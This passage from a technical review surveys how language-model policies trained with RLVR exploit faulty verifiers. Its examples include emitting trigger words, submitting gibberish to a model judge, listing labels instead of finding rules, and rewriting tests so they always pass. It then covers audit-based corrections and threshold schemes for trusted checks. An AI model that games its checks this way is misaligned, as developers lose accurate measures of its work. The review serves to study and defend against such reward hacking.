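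A developer can check for this by repeating a training run with random rewards, on problems newer than the model. Only the difference between the two runs is evidence that the policy learned anything from the verifier. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random ones did, which was about a quarter of the apparent gain.

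## Training when the policy can learn to trigger the verifier's errors

The verifier's random errors tend to average out over training. But if it always accepts one kind of wrong attempt, the policy can learn to produce that kind.

Suppose the example verifier's false positives all share one feature, such as an opening phrase, and that it accepts every attempt with that feature. Its TPR is still 0.90 and its FPR 0.05. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts at the harder problem, the advantages of the wrong attempts it accepted totalled about +199, and those of the wrong attempts it rejected about −234. With random errors, these rewards and penalties fell on the same kinds of attempt, so the penalties slightly outweighed the rewards. Now the rewards go to attempts with the feature and the penalties to attempts without it. The advantages of the 10 correct attempts total only +36, so training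 pushes the policy much harder towards the feature than towards solving the problem.

What happens to correctness depends on whether the policy can produce the feature and still solve the problem. On the easier problem, 1,000 attempts might look like this:

| | Before training | Policy adds the feature to every attempt | Feature replaces the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 200 | 200 | 0 |
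| Accepted attempts | 220 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 82% | 20% | 0% |

In the middle column, every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so GRPO has no further training signal. In the last column, the policy has also stopped solving the problem. J started at 0.85 in both cases.

### Planted errors in arithmetic problems

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both results by introducing errors into a perfect verifier. Their policies had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer exactly, so the team could reward the policy with the faulty verifier and still track its true accuracy. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the policy made four attempts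 at each of 64 new questions.

The team then tested the trained models on 500 further questions. The percentages are for a single attempt:

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
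| Rejects right answers that use a common layout marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, true accuracy lags behind the accuracy reached by training with a perfect verifier but eventually gets close to it. In a plateau, true accuracy improves but levels off before getting that close. In a collapse, it falls. Only false positives that the policy could learn to trigger caused a plateau or a collapse.

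Predictable false negatives did much less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by padding its responses with repeated words. Both then learned the arithmetic. The policy can adapt this way only if it can find some form of the right answer that the verifier accepts, so it can't learn from a subject in which the verifier rejects everything.

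When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 training steps. After that, nearly every attempt earned the reward, so greater precision earned the policy little extra reward.

The two trigger words had such different effects because each led the model into a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. A model rewarded for "python" started writing what looked like Python code, followed by an output it had to guess because it couldn't run the code. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that almost never gave the right result.

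The collapse also removed an ability Qwen already had. Its coverage, the share of questions on which it gave at least one right answer in 16 attempts, was 86% before training and 4% after training with the "python" error. After training with the "Certainly" error, coverage was 90%, close to the 91% it reached with a perfect verifier. A developer could therefore recover most of the accuracy Qwen lost to the "Certainly" error by selecting answers with a better verifier, but after a collapse there are almost no right answers to select. OLMo lost more coverage on the plateau, reaching 83% compared with 96% with a perfect verifier.

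### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes with two quantities that a developer can measure before training. One is the trigger's initial frequency, the share of the untrained policy's attempts that contain it. This matters because a policy can't be rewarded for a trigger it never produces. In a further test, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier error triggered by that word had no effect on it.

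The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether attempts that contain the trigger are better or worse than the policy's other attempts:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of attempts that contain the trigger

The true advantage is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. On a problem the policy solves 20% of the time, it is +2 for a correct attempt and −0.5 for a wrong one. The trigger's conditional advantage is therefore +0.75 if half the attempts containing it are correct, and −0.5 if none are.

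To test these predictors, Egashira and colleagues took 10,240 attempts by the untrained OLMo model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted anything containing one of the phrases. These four cases are typical:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
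| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A common phrase with a positive conditional advantage leads to a plateau, because the policy can use it while adding correctly. A rare phrase with a positive conditional advantage can also cause a plateau, because it becomes more common as the policy learns to answer correctly. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear before the policy learns to exploit it.

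The starting FPR can't distinguish these cases. "To the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common, but one policy reached 68% and the other 2%. Lowering the FPR can also make the outcome worse. When the team made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. One likely reason is that errors on both sides average out near the right answer, while rewarding errors on only one side, for example overestimates, pushes the policy in that direction.

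The effect on training also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier accepted "python" attempts only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but didn't collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier, probably because a correct answer always earned the reward, while an attempt with the trigger earned it only some of the time. Some triggers are also hard to produce. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, most policies never learned to hit that range often, and training was only delayed.

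Three random seeds gave the same pattern of outcomes, as did a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the team tested the two predictions on only one model and one kind of problem, using triggers they had chosen themselves. A developer with a real verifier usually doesn't know what its triggers are. To estimate their frequency and conditional advantage, the developer would first have to collect attempts the verifier wrongly accepts and work out what they have in common.

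### When accepted errors take over

The share of accepted attempts that are wrong can grow even while the policy is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which this share grows and conditions under which correctness falls while reward rises. They treat training as a smooth climb towards a higher acceptance rate and assume the verifier never rejects a correct attempt.

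Let s be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. The share of all attempts that are correct is then s(1 − h). Reward rises while correctness falls during some part of training exactly when, at some moment,

s × (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of change of s)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted attempts shift towards wrong ones. The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more attempts. Suppose the verifier accepts 200 correct and 40 wrong attempts out of 1,000, so s is 24% and h is 17%. If further training raises s to 25% and h above 20%, the policy has become less accurate.

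To find out when h grows, Moya and colleagues divide attempts into correct ones (C), accepted errors (E) and rejected ones (R). For each group, g is the change to the policy's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

(g_E − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + h × |g_E − g_C|² > 0

The dot between the first two brackets is a dot product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. Moya and colleagues call this term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct attempts. For example, the policy might learn to write tidy, confident solutions because correct ones tend to look that way. If accepted errors look even tidier, this will favour them. If accepted errors look more like rejected attempts, the leakage is probably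 negative.

The second term, hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted attempts. It is never negative, and it grows with h if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors can therefore reinforce themselves, because they receive more of the reward as they become more common.

The condition is simpler if the policy has one separate parameter for each of the three groups. The first term would then be −1 and the second 2h, so the share of accepted errors would grow only if they made up more than half of accepted attempts. With 200 correct and 40 wrong attempts accepted, their share would shrink. On the harder problem, with all 10 correct attempts and about 50 wrong ones accepted, it would grow. A policy could therefore improve on easy problems and learn to exploit the verifier on hard ones in the same run.

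Real policies share their parameters between all kinds of attempt, so leakage can take other values. If it is positive, accepted errors can become more common however rare they are. Something similar probably happened when Egashira and colleagues rewarded rare phrases that went with right answers. But the condition applies only to the policy at a given moment and can stop holding as training continues. A developer also can't check it from the verdicts alone, because they don't show which accepted attempts are wrong.

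### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, using a rule-based matcher to check answers and a language model to recheck those the matcher rejected. As a reference, they had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. GPT-4o had agreed closely with two human annotators in a separate test.

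With the rule-based matcher alone, the policy reached an average of 55.0% on six benchmarks. Adding a small reasoning model as a second judge raised this to 57.3%. The team then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. This made it more accurate on a fixed set of test answers, but the policy trained with it reached a best average of only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while its accuracy according to GPT-4o fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge often accepted.

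Huang and colleagues then tested various verifiers on 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answer. The precision and TPR below are for answers that the rule-based matcher had not accepted:

| Verifier | Precision | TPR | Accepts meaningless symbols | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | Yes |
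| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | No |

Higher accuracy on ordinary answers therefore did not predict whether a policy would exploit the verifier, although xVerify was both the most accurate of the three and the hardest to fool. xVerify gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, so there is no written reasoning for a misleading answer to influence. Training it to choose only between correct and incorrect may also have taught it to ignore irrelevant text.

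The original small model accepted meaningless symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned one, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover how. A stronger policy or a longer run might have found a way, so one successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

Chance can also affect whether training collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against a language-model judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed. In most of the collapsed runs, the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit an empty response.

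The rule-based matcher didn't have this problem because it compared the final answer with a reliable key, which an opening brace never matches. But a verifier that follows fixed rules can still be easy to exploit if those rules test the wrong thing.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this problem with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The policy has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Many differently worded rules can be right, so the verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains and checks that it gives every train the correct label, instead of comparing the response with an answer key.

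A policy can satisfy this check by listing the eastbound trains, even though such a list can't be used to classify a new train. Some models did this openly, while GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule by naming the particular cars that eastbound trains carried.

To detect such responses, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept all their properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of OLMo-3-7B, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the verifier used renamed puzzles, no gap appeared.

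This is good evidence that the weak check caused the behaviour, though it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle. The policy's ability to find real rules stopped improving but didn't collapse.

Some released models took the same shortcut. GPT-5-nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 did so on only 4 of all 1,000. GPT-5-mini never took the shortcut at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at high. Extra test-time compute can therefore go into satisfying the verifier instead of solving the problem. But a larger reasoning budget also raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 8% to 44%, so a good deal of the extra reasoning was useful.

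Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. Their survey of released models supports this less strongly than their training experiment does. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut. The third, OLMo-3.1, had more RLVR training and used the shortcut 13 times.

### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

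A policy may learn to exploit a verifier before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one, and some of those solutions may contain cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such a model then goes through reinforcement learning. The policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the solution file and the file containing the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

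When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, both from the Qwen family. The others got better at solving the puzzles themselves. The team then collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The test could not filter them out because they had been written to pass it.

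After fine-tuning on these few solutions, the models that had resisted cheating still almost never cheated, but some began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, and their ability to solve the puzzles declined. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target instead. Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained on these puzzles also exploited visible tests in ordinary programming problems.

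The team then kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and varied the proportion that cheated. Three small models began cheating earlier with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that had mostly not cheated before, eventually cheated about 80% of the time at all three proportions. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's initial frequency matters, though here the frequency of cheating in the fine-tuning data is a proxy for its frequency in the policy's own attempts. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar result in the same environment. Its policy was fine-tuned on solutions of which 10% cheated, and during RLVR it stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead.

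These policies could rewrite the verifier, which is a much more powerful exploit than finding a phrase that it scores too highly. A developer can prevent this by keeping the verifier where the policy can't change it, but that wouldn't fix flaws in the verifier.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A verifier isn't necessarily exploitable just because its false positives recur every time. The weak MBPP tests mentioned in the previous section come from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which studies this question unusually carefully. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. Three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, were trained to write Python programs for 250 tasks. One version of each model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105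 per task. Everything else was the same, and each version was trained five times for 400 steps.

In the main experiment, with a Qwen model, the original tests gave the policy 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger set did. On new tasks, the policy trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points more accurate, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74 points. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the result met that standard.

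The policy wasn't learning to exploit the tests, as far as Zhang could tell. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests didn't grow during training. In the category of error that earned the most reward, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one program that fooled the tests. The untrained models also made most of the same kinds of mistake, so training with the weak tests mainly failed to correct errors that the policy already made.

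Zhang's results also show why GRPO gave the policy little incentive to trigger these errors. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so when a group contains both, the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, however, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received a positive advantage. Even these groups didn't become more common.

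The difference from Egashira and colleagues' experiments is probably that a wrong program works only for its own task. In their experiments, the word "Certainly" earned a reward on every question, so every update could strengthen the same habit. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass one task's weak tests, but writing such programs more often won't help on most other tasks. Rewriting the tests, when the policy can do so, is more like saying "Certainly" because it works on every task.

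Only about half of the 2,821 such programs that Zhang examined from the Qwen runs were really wrong. Others failed the larger test set because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits.

This doesn't prove that weak tests are harmless. The models improved by about 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks and by less than 2 points on another benchmark, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce. The upper bound on the loss, 0.75 points, is roughly a third of the average improvement. On new tasks whose original tests were weak, the Qwen policy trained with weak tests scored 1.6 points lower than its counterpart, but the DeepSeek model showed the reverse, so this may not be a real effect.

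The earlier finding of no growth over 800 steps comes from longer runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, three with each set of tests. The evidence is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model but weaker for Llama, because the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points in Llama 63% of the time.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong programs. Before training, each model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set. In the Qwen runs, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. These repairs would make the reward a more accurate measure of progress, but Zhang's results suggest that they would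 improve these small models very little.

### How far the evidence extends

Nearly all of these experiments used small models. Zhang's had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those trained by Huang, Helff, Khalifa and their colleagues had at most 8 billion. Egashira and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model, which is about the largest size used for policies in this field, according to Gupta and Joshi. Most tasks are in mathematics, and programming is the other main subject. The heavy reliance on Qwen models noted earlier could also affect the results, since some Qwen models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments learned to cheat when a Llama model of similar size did not.

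Using a larger policy could make the problem better or worse. A more capable policy can solve more problems honestly, so it needs shortcuts less, as with the full GPT-5 on the train puzzles. But it can also find exploits that a weaker policy would miss. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and have many more ways to interfere with a check.

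There is some evidence that the most capable systems look for ways to influence their scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored. This happened during an evaluation rather than training, so it doesn't show that errors in a training verifier caused the behaviour.

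## Using a small number of trusted checks well

A developer who suspects that a policy is exploiting its verifier can examine the reward curve for the whole run, along with hundreds of attempts and their verdicts from every training step. But these data can't show whether the accepted attempts are correct unless the developer also knows something about correctness from another source. Trusted checks are the most direct source, and because they are expensive, the developer has to choose carefully where to use them.

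### Why more verdicts do not help

Consider three cases in which the verifier accepts two attempts, A and B, at the same problem. Only A is correct in the first case, only B in the second, and both in the third. The verifier, the starting policy and the training algorithm are the same in all three.

Training then goes the same way in each world. The policy starts with the same parameters, so with the same random draws it writes the same attempts. The verifier gives them the same verdicts, the algorithm makes the same update, and the next step again starts from the same policy. The three training records therefore stay identical however long the run lasts. Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove three limits on what the record can reveal, even if it includes every attempt, verdict, probability and gradient:

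- **Detection.** A monitor that sees only the record raises the alarm as often in the third world, where nothing is wrong, as in the first. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.
- **Identification.** Knowing that some accepted attempts are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. A monitor that blames B is right in the first world and wrong in the second. For any accepted attempt, there is a possible world in which the monitor misjudges it at least half the time.
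- **Control.** An update that makes B rarer and A more common helps in the first world and does harm in the second. No rule based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct attempts.

The last limit also applies to GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The penalty restricts how far the policy can move, whether or not it moves in the right direction. Moya and colleagues show that if K is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved, the share of attempts that are accepted errors can change by at most √(K/2). In their idealized model, K can't exceed (1 − s)/β, where s is the acceptance rate at the start and β is the strength of the penalty. If s is 22% and β is 1, the bound still allows the share of accepted errors to rise by up to 62 percentage points. A much stronger penalty would lower this bound, but would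 also limit any increase in correct attempts.

Some monitors can still work despite these results, which assume that any accepted attempt might be right or wrong. People can often tell which it is without a trusted check. For example, a single opening brace clearly doesn't solve a mathematics problem, so a monitor that looks for such responses may work well. A second automated verifier can also help, but only if someone knows how its verdicts relate to correctness, and finding that out usually requires labelled attempts.

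### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues propose using trusted checks on some accepted attempts to change the training update. Their method, projected audit correction, adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. The policy makes a batch of attempts and the verifier judges them as usual.
2. Each accepted attempt gets a trusted check with a known probability ρ.
3. Each accepted error that an audit finds counts as 1/ρ errors, to make up for those that nobody audited. If ρ is 0.25, it counts as four.
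4. From these weighted errors, the algorithm estimates d, the change to the policy's parameters that would make accepted errors more common fastest. It also estimates g, the change that would raise the acceptance rate fastest.
5. It removes the part of d that points along g and subtracts what is left, multiplied by a strength λ, from the ordinary update.

In symbols, the subtracted correction is λ × d′, where

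d′ = d − (g · d / |g|²) × g

Removing the correction's component along g protects correct attempts. The policy uses the same parameters for correct attempts and accepted errors, so making the errors less likely can make correct attempts less likely too. A correction at right angles to g doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. If the verifier never rejects a correct attempt, the acceptance rate is the share of correct attempts plus the share of accepted errors, so any share the correction takes from accepted errors must go to correct attempts.

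Accepted errors then become rarer, and correct attempts more common, whenever

λ × |d′|² > g · d

The right side is the rate at which ordinary training makes accepted errors more common. A correction weaker than this may still lower the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, even as the number of accepted errors grows.

This guarantee assumes that audits are exact and cover every accepted error, and that updates are infinitely small. Auditing a random sample gives the right correction on average, as long as every accepted attempt has some chance of selection, but a single update can still move in the wrong direction. If the verifier also rejects correct attempts, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

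If we ignore step 5's projection, subtracting λ × d is equivalent to penalizing the policy for each accepted error that an audit finds. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, an audited error gets a reward of 1 − 4 = −3. On average, three unaudited errors still get +1 for each audited one, so the four rewards add up to zero, as if a trusted check had rejected all four. (GRPO's normalization makes this only approximately true.) At ρ = 0.01, one error in 100 would get −99 and the rest +1. The average would still be zero, but a single attempt could dominate an update.

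### How the correction worked on a language model

To test the method, Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, a task with an obvious loophole. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, producing a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors earlier, so the model could earn the reward by copying it.

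The model first learned from a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending. It then had 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 attempts each. These are averages over five runs, measured on new prompts:

| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted attempts audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
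| Projected correction, half audited | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

With GRPO alone, the policy nearly always copied the hint. Auditing a quarter of accepted attempts prevented this with about 72 trusted checks per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

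The projection made learning faster, but the simpler version without it did at least as well by the end. When every accepted attempt was audited, the projected version reached 85% correctness on a small set of separate prompts after five rounds, against 66% without projection. A developer with a small team could reasonably start with the simpler version.

This was a favourable test because copied hints made up more than half of accepted attempts at the start, so almost any sample of audits would find many. They were also all the same kind of error, so finding one was informative about the rest. If only 1% of accepted attempts were wrong, 72 audits would find no errors about half the time. If the errors had little in common, finding one might hardly affect the others.

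### Alternating with a trusted verifier

A trusted verifier can also set all the rewards on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic problems, switching between a verifier with planted errors and a perfect one.

When the planted error had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps kept accuracy improving, though it lagged behind a run with perfect rewards. When the error had caused a collapse, occasional use of the perfect verifier only slowed the decline. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

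In most of these runs, the policy still learned to trigger the faulty verifier, and the verifier's FPR rose to 1, but the policy also learned to combine the trigger with correct work. Once every attempt contains the trigger, the faulty verifier accepts them all and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. The policy then learns only from the trusted steps, and the other steps are wasted but do no further harm.

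A collapse is probably harder to prevent because, before this happens, the faulty steps move the policy towards a way of answering that almost never works. A trusted step can't reinforce correct attempts that the policy has stopped making.

Even when alternation keeps training from failing, the verifier may end up accepting everything the trained policy writes, and then the developer can't use it to choose among attempts.

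Alternation also takes many trusted checks. Egashira and colleagues trained their policies for up to 500 steps, with 256 attempts per step. Over 500 steps, using the trusted check on one step in 10 would take 12,800 checks, and using it on half the steps would take 64,000. If an expert spent 20 minutes on each check, that would be about 4,300 or 21,000 hours of work. The method is realistic only if the trusted check is a program or a more expensive model. Concentrating the trusted steps early, before the policy has learned the trigger, might reduce the number needed, but the team did not report testing this.

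### Repairing the verifier

Audits and trusted steps don't fix the verifier's flaws, so the developer has to pay for more of them in the next run. Repairing the verifier costs money once and improves every later verdict.

Repairing some tasks removes many more false positives than repairing others. In Zhang's experiment, 18 tasks caused about half of the false positives. If each repair took an expert two hours, all 18 would take 36 hours. Zhang found those tasks with a larger set of tests. A developer without a larger set could have an expert read a few accepted programs per task and first repair the tasks with the most errors.

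When an audit finds an error that the verifier accepted, the developer should also ask whether the same trick would work on other problems. Verifier flaws that the policy could exploit on every problem deserve attention first, even if they have caused few errors so far.

Answer keys and formal statements also need trusted checks. If an answer key is wrong, every attempt it accepts has the same wrong answer, so a trusted check of one or two of those attempts will reveal the error.

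New tests can introduce new errors. Most of the model-written tests described earlier, for example, rejected the reference solution. Before using a repaired test, the developer should check that it accepts several solutions known to be correct, preferably ones that take different approaches, and that it rejects the wrong attempts that prompted the repair.

### Deciding which outputs need a trusted check

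*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule with two thresholds for handling a deployed policy's outputs as they arrive. The rule accepts outputs that an inexpensive verifier scores above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a trusted check.

The thresholds are easy to work out if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct, and so on. Let a trusted check cost 1 unit, a wrong acceptance a units and a wrong rejection b units. For an output with score w, the expected costs are

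accept: a × (1 − w)

reject: b × w

check: 1

Let w be the probability that an answer is correct, and let a and b be the losses from a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection, measured in trusted checks. Accepting the answer has a lower expected loss than checking it if w is above 1 − 1/a, and rejecting it has a lower expected loss than checking it if w is below 1/b. If a is 20 and b is 5, the developer should accept answers with w above 0.95, reject those with w below 0.20 and check the rest.

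A calibrated verifier saves money only on outputs that it scores close to 0 or 1. If half of all outputs are correct, a verifier that always gives a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every output would still need a trusted check.

### Setting the thresholds without trusting the scores

Real scores may be badly calibrated, and the mix of problems can change, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results come in. The developer chooses a target α for the share of wrong outputs that the procedure accepts without a trusted check, and a target β for the share of correct outputs that it rejects without one. If the trusted check makes no mistakes, these shares are the procedure's FPR and FNR.

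The algorithm also sends a random fraction q of high-scoring and low-scoring outputs to the trusted check. Otherwise, it would never detect the mistakes of a verifier that gave everything a high score.

The upper threshold moves whenever a trusted check finds a wrong output. If the output scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q, where η is a step size. If it scored lower, the threshold falls by ηα, or by ηα/q if the output came from a random audit of the low-scoring group. Dividing by q makes up for the outputs that nobody checked. With α at 5%, each upward step balances 19 downward ones, so the threshold settles where about 5% of wrong outputs score above it. The lower threshold works the same way, using outputs that the checks find correct.

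Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

FPR ≤ α + (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

where N is the number of wrong outputs so far and q is the smallest audit probability. The same bound holds for the FNR, with β in place of α and the number of correct outputs as N. It requires no assumptions about the problems, the policy or the verifier's scores.

This generality makes the guarantee weak until N is very large. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the amount added to α is about 53 percentage points after 500 wrong outputs, 10 points after 10,000 and 3 points after 100,000. In practice, the error rates settled close to their targets much sooner. With both targets at 5%, they ended between 4.3% and 5.4% on mathematics problems and small sudokus, though the step sizes and starting thresholds differed between tasks.

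### Measured savings

On the sudoku task, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4 × 4 puzzles one digit at a time and another language model scored each move. The trusted check was a program that compared the move with the solution:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Trusted checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
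| Two thresholds, targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Two thresholds, targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| No trusted checks | 33.6% | 0 |

The procedure could therefore save 46% of the trusted checks and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the policy most needs supervision. Accuracy there was 60% with about 2 trusted checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when every answer was checked. The scores were less informative on these problems, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.88 on easy ones, so more outputs had scores in the middle range.

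### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose the example verifier gives scores, and 200 of 1,000 outputs are correct. With its usual single threshold, it accepts 180 correct and 40 wrong outputs. The developer replaces that threshold with two, which divide the outputs like this:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 138 | 2 | Accept |
| Middle | 58 | 82 | Trusted check |
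| Low | 4 | 716 | Reject |

The 140 outputs in the middle all get a trusted check. The developer also audits 14 of the high-scoring outputs and 36 of the low-scoring ones at random, for a total of 190. Here is how this compares with the alternatives, ignoring the few errors that the random audits might catch:

| Method | Trusted checks | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
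| Single threshold | 0 | 180 | 40 |
| Single threshold, then check everything accepted | 220 | 180 | 0 |
| Two thresholds with random audits | 190 | 196 | 2 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |

At 20 minutes per check, using two thresholds takes 63 hours of expert time, compared with 333 hours for checking everything. The method in the second row takes only 30 more checks than two thresholds and accepts no wrong outputs, so it may be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is dangerous and missing a correct one is only inconvenient.

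The same thresholds work less well on the harder problem, where only 10 of 1,000 outputs are correct. If the scores separate correct and wrong outputs equally well there, the high-scoring group will contain about seven correct outputs and two or three wrong ones. The FPR is still only 0.25%, but about a quarter of the outputs accepted without a check are wrong. Checking every output in this group would fix this and take only nine or ten more checks.

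The error guarantee also holds only on average over all outputs. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds do not depend on the content of the problem. A developer can group problems by difficulty and set separate thresholds for each group, but each group then needs enough trusted checks of its own.

### When the trusted check is wrong

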